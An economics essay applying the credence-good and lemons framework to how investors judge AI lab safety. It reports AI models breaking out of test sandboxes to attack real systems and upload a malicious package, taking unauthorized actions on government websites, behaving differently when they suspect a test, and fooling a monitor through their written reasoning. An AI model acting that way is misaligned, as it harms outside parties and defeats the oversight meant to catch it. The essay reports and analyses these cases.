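# AI Safety as a Credence Good and the Lemons Problem for Capital Markets

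## What investors in an AI lab buy, and what they cannot see

A credence good is a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox seldom finds out whether the old one had failed. The safety of a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable general AI models, may be a credence good for its investors. They can follow the lab's revenue each quarter but have no comparable way to track the chance that one of its models does serious damage. Investors who cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one have no reason to pay more for the careful one, which then bears the cost of its precautions alone. This is a version of the lemons problem, named after the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that bad used cars ("lemons") can drive good ones off the market.

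Labs need a great deal of outside money, so its price matters to them. A lab that raises $20 billion at a $1 trillion valuation sells a stake of about 2%. At half that valuation, it has to sell about 4%. If investors paid more for shares in safer labs, precautions would make capital cheaper, and labs would have a selfish reason to take them.

### Who puts up the money

Most of the money for independent labs has come from private funding rounds. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in a round that drew nearly every kind of private investor. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round (Anthropic, 2026). They are venture-type firms, which back young private companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. The sovereign funds GIC and Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi, which invest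 on behalf of states, also took part, as did asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which mostly manage other people's savings. Large cloud computing companies put in another $15 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon.

Technology companies provide an even larger share of the investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Together, the three account for about nine-tenths of the round. Individuals, a newer group of investors, put in more than $3 billion through their banks, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round*.

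A technology company rarely buys into a lab for the return on the shares alone. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and customers can buy Claude through their clouds and Microsoft's. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through cloud marketplaces. An investor with that many ties to a lab may accept a high share price for reasons that have little to do with safety or the return on the shares.

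Public shareholders began investing in AI labs on a large scale in 2026. Anyone who owned stock in Alphabet or Meta already owned part of an AI lab, but only as part of a large advertising business. In June, SpaceX, which has an AI division alongside its rocket business, raised $75 billion on the stock market. Anthropic passed that sum in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), with a sale whose final total Anthropic (2026) put at about $93.5 billion. Listing appeals to the labs because it opens them to the widest possible range of investors, as Fiegerman (2026) noted in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, and lets early backers and employees sell their shares.

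The newcomers are also the investors least able to look inside a lab. A private person with a brokerage account can't ask for meetings and bring engineers, as a fund about to commit a billion dollars can. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allotted up to 20% of the shares on offer to such people. Others may come to own the stock without choosing it, through the index funds in their retirement plans, as *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) points out. Index funds buy at the market price without any separate assessment of safety.

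All these investors buy a claim on the lab's future profits, but they get much less say in how the lab runs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its listing, sets out the terms on its cover page. An ordinary share carries one vote, but a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The shares that Amazon and Google hold carry almost no votes. The company must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This structure may well produce a safer lab than a shareholder vote would, but buying shares does not give an investor the power to order precautions.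 Investors have to judge the lab's care from outside, before paying.

Some large investors attach conditions to their money, and the known conditions concern things both sides can observe. Amazon's commitment to OpenAI includes $35 billion that depends on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to prospectus exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It is much harder to find a number that a contract about safety could use.

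### What "safety" covers

Part of the difficulty is that "safety" covers several things, and a lab can be good at one and bad at another. People usually mean model behaviour, or whether a model does what its developer and users intend and refuses to help someone who wants to do harm. Anthropic warned investors about both kinds of failure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights warnings about autonomous systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" and about people who use models for phishing, malware and attacks on infrastructure.

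A lab's security matters separately from how its model behaves. Good behavior in the lab's own products offers little protection if thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

The precautions a lab takes internally, before any customer uses a model, matter more as labs use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could spoil that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Shareholders cannot observe how much access staff give such a model or how closely they monitor it.

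Safety also includes a lab's willingness to hold back a release when its tests turn out badly. In a race for customers, this can cost more than all the other parts of safety combined. It is also very hard to judge in advance because the lab may not have faced that choice yet, and when it does delay a release, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reason was safety or ordinary engineering trouble. After reading the prospectus closely, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the danger and its own readiness to pay real costs for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. This is one reader's inference about motives, but if it is right, Anthropic expected buyers of its shares to see that readiness as an expense rather than a merit.

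Neither an AI lab nor its investors know exactly how safe the lab is. Anthropic reported that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". But the lab knows how much it spends on precautions, which tests it ran or skipped, and what worries its staff, while investors do not. Long warnings in a prospectus narrow this gap only slightly, because most of them describe hazards that any frontier lab faces, and a careless lab could print the same ones.

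### Two labs

Suppose two AI labs are alike except that one is careful and the other careless. Each is worth $100 billion if nothing goes wrong. A serious incident costs shareholders $50 billion through lawsuits, lost customers or the forced withdrawal of a product. The chance of an incident in a given period is 2% at the careful lab and 10% at the careless one. The careful lab's precautions cost $3 billion.

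| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nothing goes wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a serious incident | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss (chance × 50) | 1 | 5 |
| Value before the cost of care | 99 | 95 |
| Cost of care | 3 | 0 |
| Value after the cost of care | 96 | 95 |

Care adds 4 to the value of the company and costs 3, so it is profitable for the owners if investors can see it. We assume for now that the owners pay for precautions before selling the whole company. Owners who can prove their care sell for 99 and keep 96, which is 1 more than careless owners keep. If investors cannot see the care, they pay the same price with or without it, so owners who spend the 3 do not recover it.

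The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a serious incident at a real lab, or for how much a given precaution lowers it. The margin is also thin, since with these probabilities care pays only if an incident costs the shareholders more than 37.5. The example also simplifies by having the owners sell the whole company. Anthropic's public offering came to about 6% of the company, at the valuation in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and owners who keep most of their shares also keep most of the risk. Owners who sell everything no longer have that reason to take care, so their only remaining motive is the effect on the sale price.

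The 50 counts only the shareholders' loss. A disaster could cost the rest of the world far more, but a share price need not reflect harm that shareholders never pay for. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure partly because firms do not put a price on the harm their systems do to others. They also argue that firms fail to measure and reduce the costs they bear themselves, and the example is about that narrower failure. Even investors who care only about their own money would want the careful lab's precautions if they could see them.

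The example also assumes that investors care only about average returns. Many people dislike uncertainty itself, and Tomei and colleagues account for this by valuing an investment at E(X) − λ·σ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the outcomes spread) and λ measures how much the investor minds the spread. The standard deviation is 7 for the careful lab and 15 for the careless one, so an investor with a λ of 0.1 would value the labs at 98.3 and 93.5, and the gap between them would grow from 4 to 4.8. Investors with shares in many companies should mind the swings of any single one somewhat less. Setting λ to zero simplifies the arithmetic and, if anything, understates the value of visible care.

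### The basic terms

These investors face what economists call information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not. The owners know which kind of lab they run, but the investors cannot tell the two kinds apart. A safety premium is the extra price investors pay for a lab's shares, or the lower return they accept, because they believe the lab is safer. In the example, the premium would be 4 if investors could see how careful each lab was. Because the premium depends on what investors believe, a careless lab that they mistook for a careful one would also receive it.

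Moral hazard is the temptation to skimp on effort that the other party cannot see. An owner who gets the same price with or without precautions saves 3 by dropping them. Adverse selection is the loss of good sellers from a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. Suppose a careful lab is worth 99 and a careless one 95, and investors who think a lab is equally likely to be either offer the average, 97. The careful lab's owners may well refuse to sell at that price, leaving investors to pay 97 for the careless lab. AI labs probably suffer from some of each problem, since an owner can cut a testing budget in an afternoon but cannot change the staff's habits and competence as quickly.

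In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing course, given what everyone else is doing, and people's expectations turn out to be right. Suppose investors trust every lab to take precautions and pay 99. An owner who skips the precautions keeps 99, while one who takes them keeps 96, so owners skip them and the investors turn out to be wrong, which means this is not an equilibrium. If investors instead expect no precautions, they pay 95. An owner who took precautions anyway would keep 92, so nobody does, and the investors are right. This is an equilibrium, but it is bad even for the owners, who would each have kept 96 if investors could see them taking precautions.

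Real markets do not always collapse when buyers cannot inspect what they buy, and some sellers in them get a good price for honest work. For AI labs, it is an open question when a safety claim that nobody can check can still earn a better price from investors, and when empty claims drive out real spending on safety.

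## Is AI safety a credence good?

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give examples of both, clothes for search goods and wine for experience goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, with repair services as a typical example.

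The term "credence good" has since come to cover two kinds of ignorance. In the first, buyers do not know what they need, which *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) treats as the key feature of a credence good. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine of a car that needed only a small adjustment, the car runs and the owner can't tell that the new engine was unnecessary. In the second, buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it. Organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna are the usual examples, since the tuna tastes the same however the crew caught it.

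Investors in an AI lab, who want a low chance of a serious incident, are mostly in the position of the tuna buyer. They also share some of the car owner's problem, because the right amount of care depends on how dangerous the lab's models are, which the lab's staff can judge better than they can.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe three ways an expert can fail or cheat a customer: doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment) and billing for work that never happened (overcharging). An AI lab can likewise skip tests it needs, run expensive tests that catch nothing important, or report precautions it never took. Undertreatment is harder to spot at a lab than at a garage, because the owner of a badly repaired car finds out when it won't start, while a lab that takes too few precautions usually looks fine. In the worked example, the careless lab gets through nine periods in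 ten without a serious incident.

### Sorting the parts of a lab's safety

Investors can inspect some parts of a lab's safety much more easily than others.

| Part of safety | What investors can learn before buying | What they can learn later | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse in tests | How released models respond to known tricks | Whether new tricks work | Search good |
| Incident record | Past incidents that came to light | New incidents, if someone notices them | Experience good |
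| Security | The lab's stated practices | Thefts that someone discovers | Mostly a credence good |
| Hidden flaws in a model's aims | Very little | Very little until a flaw does damage | Credence good |
| Readiness to stop | Promises | What the lab did, though seldom why | Credence good until the choice comes |

Resistance to misuse comes closest to a search good because anyone with access to a released model can try to get harmful help from it before buying shares in its developer. But the result covers only the tricks the testers tried, at the time they tried them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in that report that its classifiers (automatic filters) for some chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier.

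Security is much harder to test. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) gives the example of a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it sets and beeps but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would not be conclusive, since the burglar may be incompetent or dishonest. Real burglars also look for whatever gap the test missed, so even an actual break-in is a poor guide to the next one. An AI lab may also not notice a theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place.

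A lab's readiness to stop becomes partly visible when it faces the choice. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its top Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was not slowing development more broadly. Investors could see that it had held a model back but not how much revenue it gave up.

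### How little a clean record teaches

Investors who judge a lab by its incident record learn far more slowly than wine drinkers, who learn from one glass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how slowly. It multiplies the odds that the lab is careful by the probability of the evidence at a careful lab divided by its probability at a careless one.

Suppose investors start out thinking that a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the odds are 1. A careful lab has a clean period 98% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. After n clean periods in a row the odds are

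(0.98 / 0.90)ⁿ ≈ 1.089ⁿ.

To be 95% sure that the lab is careful, investors need odds of 19 to 1, which takes 35 clean periods. If the chance of an incident is instead 0.1% for a careful lab and 1% for a careless one, the ratio falls to 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and investors need 326 clean periods.

| Clean periods in a row | Chance that the lab is careful, if incident chances are 2% and 10% | The same, if they are 0.1% and 1% |
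|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 70% | 52% |
| 35 | 95% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 326 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The first clean period raises investors' confidence by about 2 percentage points. Because the two labs' values differ by $4 billion, this adds about $85 million to the price investors would offer, far less than the $3 billion the precautions cost.

Investors learn much more from an incident than from a clean period, because an incident is five times as likely at the careless lab as at the careful one. After an incident, their confidence that the lab is careful falls from 50% to 17%, and it takes about 19 clean periods to return to 50%. Careful labs can have incidents too. Even at a 2% risk per period, a lab has only about an even chance of getting through 35 periods without one.

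Safety against rare disasters is therefore an experience good in principle but a credence good in practice. Investors would eventually learn which kind of lab they own, but the 326 periods needed would take more than eighty years if each lasted three months. The formula also assumes that the chance of an incident stays constant. Labs replace their leading models far more often than once every eighty years, so most of such a long record would describe systems no longer in use.

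Tests could shorten the wait. Suppose careful labs pass a certain test 90% of the time and careless labs pass it 50% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that a lab is careful by 1.8, so investors who start at even odds would be about 95% sure after five independent passes. A test that separates labs this well would turn much of safety into a search good. If careless labs pass 85% of the time, investors need 52 passes to reach the same confidence, so the value of testing depends on how much more often careful labs pass than careless ones.

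### What the 2026 incidents revealed, and to whom

Between July and October 2026, investors received an unusual amount of evidence about what can go wrong inside AI labs. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the tests, Anthropic asked Claude models to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. It told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

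Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after recognizing that the target was real.

None of these was as serious as the incident in the worked example, which costs shareholders $50 billion. They were closer to near misses, and investors can learn about the risk of disaster from near misses only if the same weaknesses could cause both.

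Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had noticed an intrusion. Anthropic itself discovered the incidents only by searching for them. Its first search found three, the earliest from April, but missed a fourth from January, which it found in August. So at least two incidents had already happened when investors put $65 billion into the company in May, and neither they nor Anthropic knew about them. People who bought shares in the November listing could read about all four.

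A clean record can therefore mean that a lab had no incidents or that nobody looked for them. If only half of all incidents become public, the 35 clean periods in the example become 72. The problem is worse if careful labs search harder. Suppose the careful lab finds and reports every incident, while only one in five of the careless lab's incidents becomes public. Both labs then report incidents in 2% of periods, so investors can't use their records to tell them apart, however long they wait. If even fewer of the careless lab's incidents became public, a reported incident would be evidence that a lab is careful.

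Some evidence reached the public without depending on a lab's own search. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This evidence is useful for judging the industry but less useful for choosing between labs, because evidence found at every major lab barely changes the odds that any one of them is careful.

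A wine drinker knows whether they like a wine once they have drunk it, but Anthropic had trouble deciding what the incidents meant even with the transcripts. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mainly to blame. Six weeks later it withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and recklessly pursued their task. In August it had already raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of these incidents, as Axios reported.

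The October disclosures gave outsiders less information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of improper action, some of them on US government websites, and calls the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without that information investors have to rely on the company's own judgment of severity.

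Outsiders can judge an AI company's safety better if they have enough access. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their account. Ordinary shareholders cannot investigate this way, but they can read what the researchers publish.

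### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

A deeper problem is that some models recognize when they are being tested. According to the financial news site Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation, and generally complied more closely with safety expectations when it suspected either. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think this awareness was hiding important problems, partly because the company also studied the model's internal workings and its behavior in pilot deployments.

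The 2026 incidents suggest that suspecting a test can also make behavior worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise and ran it 150 times on each of several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it expects to be graded on safety, but worse if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world because a model that called this environment a simulation was right.

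If a careless lab's models pass safety tests because they recognize that they are being tested, the lab's pass rate moves closer to a careful lab's, and investors learn less from each pass. A model's resistance to known tricks remains easy to check, but its aims become harder to judge as it gets better at recognizing tests.

### Do the labs know how safe they are?

The seller of a credence good is normally an expert. A mechanic, for example, knows whether an engine needed replacing, even if the customer does not. AI labs are not comparable to a dishonest mechanic if they, too, cannot tell how safe their systems are.

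Grigg made this objection about computer security in 2008. Others had described security products as a market for lemons. Grigg agreed that buyers were in the dark but saw no reason to think that sellers were any better off. A product's benefit is easy to write down. If an attack costs C and has probability p, and the product reduces the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s, the buyer gains

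C × p × (S + s − S × s).

In the worked example, C is 50, p is 10%, S is zero and s is 0.8, because care cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%. The gain is 4, as before. Grigg argued that nobody can find out S and s, because attackers change their methods and the relevant events are too varied to count. He quoted the security researcher Ravi Sandhu: "We are completely clueless about what is good enough."

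Grigg called the result a market in silver bullets. When participants cannot tell what works, they herd toward "best practices", which protect them from blame whether or not they improve security. Grigg returned to the argument in *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), citing a survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every firm rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much it spent or how many incidents it had observed. AI labs could likewise run the same tests and publish the same kinds of reports because other labs do.

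The evidence from AI labs mostly supports Grigg on the risk that remains after all precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models posed very little risk through automating research. It based this judgment, which METR reviewed, primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of its tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to be informative. Its monitoring also had gaps. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

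But labs know much about what they did. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic built one version with exercises that teach a model to accept failure instead of working around a legitimate obstacle, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, it knew what it had left out but not how much harm this would do, and investors knew neither until September. Anthropic has since promised not to accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models, but outsiders will have the same difficulty checking whether it keeps that promise.

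A lab's effort, spending and unpublished test results are therefore credence goods in the ordinary sense, while the remaining risk is closer to Grigg's case. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a lab can be wrong about its own precautions, as Anthropic was about the open internet connection and the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

The lemons argument still holds despite this objection because it requires only that sellers know more than buyers. In Akerlof's account, which Grigg quotes, the owner of a used car has only a more accurate estimate of its quality than the buyer. Suppose a lab's owners know enough about their own practices to be 70% confident that they are careful, while investors remain at 50%. The owners value the lab at 97.8 and investors offer 97, so the owners still have some reason not to sell. Moral hazard requires even less knowledge, since owners with no idea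 how likely an incident is still know whether they spent the $3 billion.

Grigg's objection does change what care is worth. Suppose the precautions work as the example assumes with probability q, and otherwise do nothing. Their expected benefit is 4q, so they are worth their cost of 3 only if q is above 75%. At 50% they are worth 2, and investors who could watch the lab spend every dollar would still pay only 2 more. The lab and its investors would need better evidence about which precautions work before better disclosure could help.

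### A model of AI as a credence good

Economists who apply the credence-good idea to AI have mostly focused on users. The blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024) argues that most non-experts cannot judge a chatbot's answers even after reading them, so a free trial would not help. It then asks whether the same is true of safety, in which case adverse selection would start to drive safe models off the market.

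*AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint by Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), turns the idea into a formal model. Two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, an inconvenience of ℓ. It also costs c more per user to run and needs a fixed investment of F. A firm that offers it can buy truthful certification, but only a fraction λ of users can understand the certificate. The firm can raise λ by spending more on certification, at an increasing cost. Everyone notices the delay, but only users who understand the certificate recognize the benefit of fewer errors. On average, users therefore think the high-quality model is worth λv − ℓ more than the other, although everyone who uses it gets the full v.

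Firms invest according to what users perceive, which can produce what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, where both firms sell the worse model even though society would be better off if one of them switched. Suppose that v is 1, ℓ and c are 0.1 each, and 40% of users understand the certificate however much the firm spends on it. Users also prefer one firm or the other for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface, and the parameter t, here set to 1, measures the strength of these preferences. A firm then gains from being the only one to offer the better model if the fixed investment is below about 0.07, while society gains if it is below about 0.43. Between those figures, both firms stay with the worse model. If every user understood the certificate, a firm would be willing to invest up to about 0.30.

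Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's market, these firms choose their quality, as the owners of an AI lab do when they decide on precautions.

The model is about users, and investors' situation differs in two ways. First, the model's certificates are truthful and describe the quality users care about. Investors face a harder problem, because nobody knows how to measure a lab's remaining risk, so no lab can buy such a certificate for it. Second, a user who cannot read the certificate may choose the other firm, while all investors in a listed company trade at the same share price. A well-informed minority with enough money could raise that price for everyone, including index funds. Investors might therefore reward safety even if few of them understood it, provided those few had reliable information.

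## The lemons argument, premise by premise

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) offers an alternative to the usual explanation of why a car loses so much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom, which was that people enjoy owning something new. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows better than any buyer whether it is a good car or a lemon. Buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of lemons are glad to take that price, but owners of good cars would rather keep theirs, so most of the used cars on offer are lemons.

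With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality x ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its present owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is always less than the price. At a price of 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. At 1.5, the best quarter of the cars would leave the market, and the average car would be worth 1.125. The price keeps falling in this way until it reaches zero and nobody trades. Compared with a market where everyone can see quality, buyers and sellers together lose an average of 0.5 per car.

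Akerlof's broader argument applies to any market in which buyers judge a seller by the average quality of a group. There, the "returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group", so each seller has a reason to lower quality.

### From cars to AI labs

For labs that raise money, the argument has four premises: being careful costs money, labs know more than investors about how careful they are, investors cannot tell careful labs from careless ones, and investors therefore pay the same average price for both. In the worked example, that price is 95 + 4q, where q is the share of labs that investors believe are careful.

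Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, made an early version of the argument about AI customers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They compared advanced AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot evaluate. Customers who can't judge a system's risk can't adjust what they pay for it, so its developer has a reason to invest too little in safety. They also wrote that a careful company pays for testing and research, accepts limits on what its product can do, turns down some lucrative projects, and may lose the advantage of being first. But later entrants to a market sometimes do better than the first, they added, in which case a company loses less by waiting.

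Later work on AI and lemons mostly focused on customers. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) ran a user study in a simulated market that mixed good AI systems with lemons, and varied whether participants knew the share of lemons and how much they learned about each system. Investors can't look up the share of lemons among frontier labs. There are only a handful of these labs, so investors have to guess q.

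*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2019 paper, describes frontier AI markets as "prone to adverse selection" because responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims cheaply. It includes investors, along with users and insurers, among those who can't see most of the details of how labs build and safeguard their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits as the remedy. Like Akerlof, they argue from incentives, and they do not estimate how much the problem adds to a careful lab's cost of capital. They also use "adverse selection" broadly. Taking fewer precautions to save money is moral hazard, which works differently from adverse selection in the example.

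### If investors cannot see effort

Suppose first that owners decide whether to take care, and investors never observe the decision. An owner who takes care keeps 95 + 4q − 3, and one who skips it keeps 95 + 4q. Skipping care saves 3 whatever q is, so in the only equilibrium there is still no owner who takes care, and the price is 95.

A lab's owners can have too little reason to take care even when investors know a fair amount about the lab. If taking care raised investors' confidence in the lab from q₀ to q₁, the price would rise by 4 × (q₁ − q₀). That increase covers the cost of care, which is 3, only if confidence rises by at least 75 percentage points, but the first clean period raises it by about 2.

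Akerlof's point about groups applies if investors can judge the industry but not its members. With five labs, one lab that takes care adds 4 to the industry's total value, but raises the average price by only 0.8. The careful lab recovers 0.8 of the 3 it spent on care, and its four rivals share the remaining 3.2 of the added value. Even with two labs, it would recover only 2. Safer companies can also share the losses from others' accidents. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of an incident that can set back an entire industry.

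The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners sell the whole company. If they sell only a fraction s, they still benefit from lower risk on the rest, so care is worth 4 × (1 − s) to them. That exceeds the cost of 3 as long as they sell less than 25%, which gives them a reason to take care even if investors can't see it. Anthropic's public offering initially raised $81 billion, about 5% of the company's value based on the figures in Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that fraction, care would be worth 3.8 to the owners.

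After many funding rounds, though, the people in charge may own little of the lab. The 80% of their equity that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away would be worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr. This implies that together they own roughly 9% of the company. A small stake need not make them careless, because the company pays for precautions. The co-founders bear about 9% of the cost and receive about 9% of the benefit, so a precaution that is worth more to the company than it costs still makes them richer.

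The temptation returns when the lab is about to sell more shares. Precautions lower the profit that investors see in the accounts, but investors can't see the reduction in risk. Those who take the accounts at face value would pay less for a careful lab than for a careless one, which would leave the careful lab worse off than if both sold at the same average price.

### If investors cannot see what kind of lab it is

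Suppose that labs are already careful or careless, perhaps because of their staff and habits, and that the careful ones have already spent the 3 on care, which is gone whether or not they sell. Suppose also that each lab is worth 1 less to its present owners than to investors, for example because the owners have most of their wealth in it and want to spread the risk. Careful owners then accept any price of 98 or more, and careless owners any price of 94 or more.

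Careful owners sell only if investors' offer, 95 + 4q, is at least 98, which requires q to be at least 75%. At q = 50%, investors offer 97 and the careful owners withdraw. Investors realize that only careless labs are still for sale, so the price falls to 95.

| Share of labs believed careful | Price offered for every lab | Hidden effort: kept with care / without care | Hidden type: careful owners' response |
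|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 96 / 99 | Sell |
| 80% | 98.2 | 95.2 / 98.2 | Sell |
| 75% | 98 | 95 / 98 | Barely willing to sell |
| 50% | 97 | 94 / 97 | Withdraw |
| 0% | 95 | 92 / 95 | Withdraw |

Hidden effort leads to the bad outcome at every q, while hidden type does so only when investors are pessimistic enough. At q = 80%, careful owners accept 98.2 for a lab worth 99, and careless owners receive 3.2 more than their lab is worth. Pessimism could still be self-fulfilling. If investors expected only careless labs to sell, they would offer 95, and careful owners would not sell. But an investor could then profit by offering 98.1, which would attract both kinds of lab, worth 98.2 on average. When q is below 75%, no offer that attracts both kinds is profitable.

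The blog post *Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* skips this condition by assuming that buyers treat every model as potentially unsafe from the start. But if buyers know that most firms are careful, they would pay more, and the safe firms might stay in the market.

Real labs come in more than two grades. Suppose their values range evenly from 95 to 99, and owners again accept 1 less than their lab is worth. The average is 97, so owners of labs worth more than 98 withdraw. The average of the rest is 96.5, so owners of labs worth more than 97.5 withdraw too. The process stops at a price of 96, with only the less safe half of the labs still for sale.

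In Akerlof's model, the car market disappears because a car's quality can fall to zero. Here, safety accounts for only a small part of a lab's value, so even the worst lab is worth 95. The lemons problem can cost a careful lab up to 4, but it can't make the market disappear.

### Why selling shares can look like bad news

Most labs that raise money issue new shares rather than sell the whole company. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf analyzed that case in their 1984 paper *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*. In their model, managers know what the company is worth and act for its existing shareholders. If investors undervalue the company, new shareholders gain at the expense of existing ones, so managers may give up a good investment rather than issue shares to fund it. Issuing shares is attractive when investors overvalue the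 company. Investors therefore treat a new issue as a hint that the shares are overvalued, and offer less for them.

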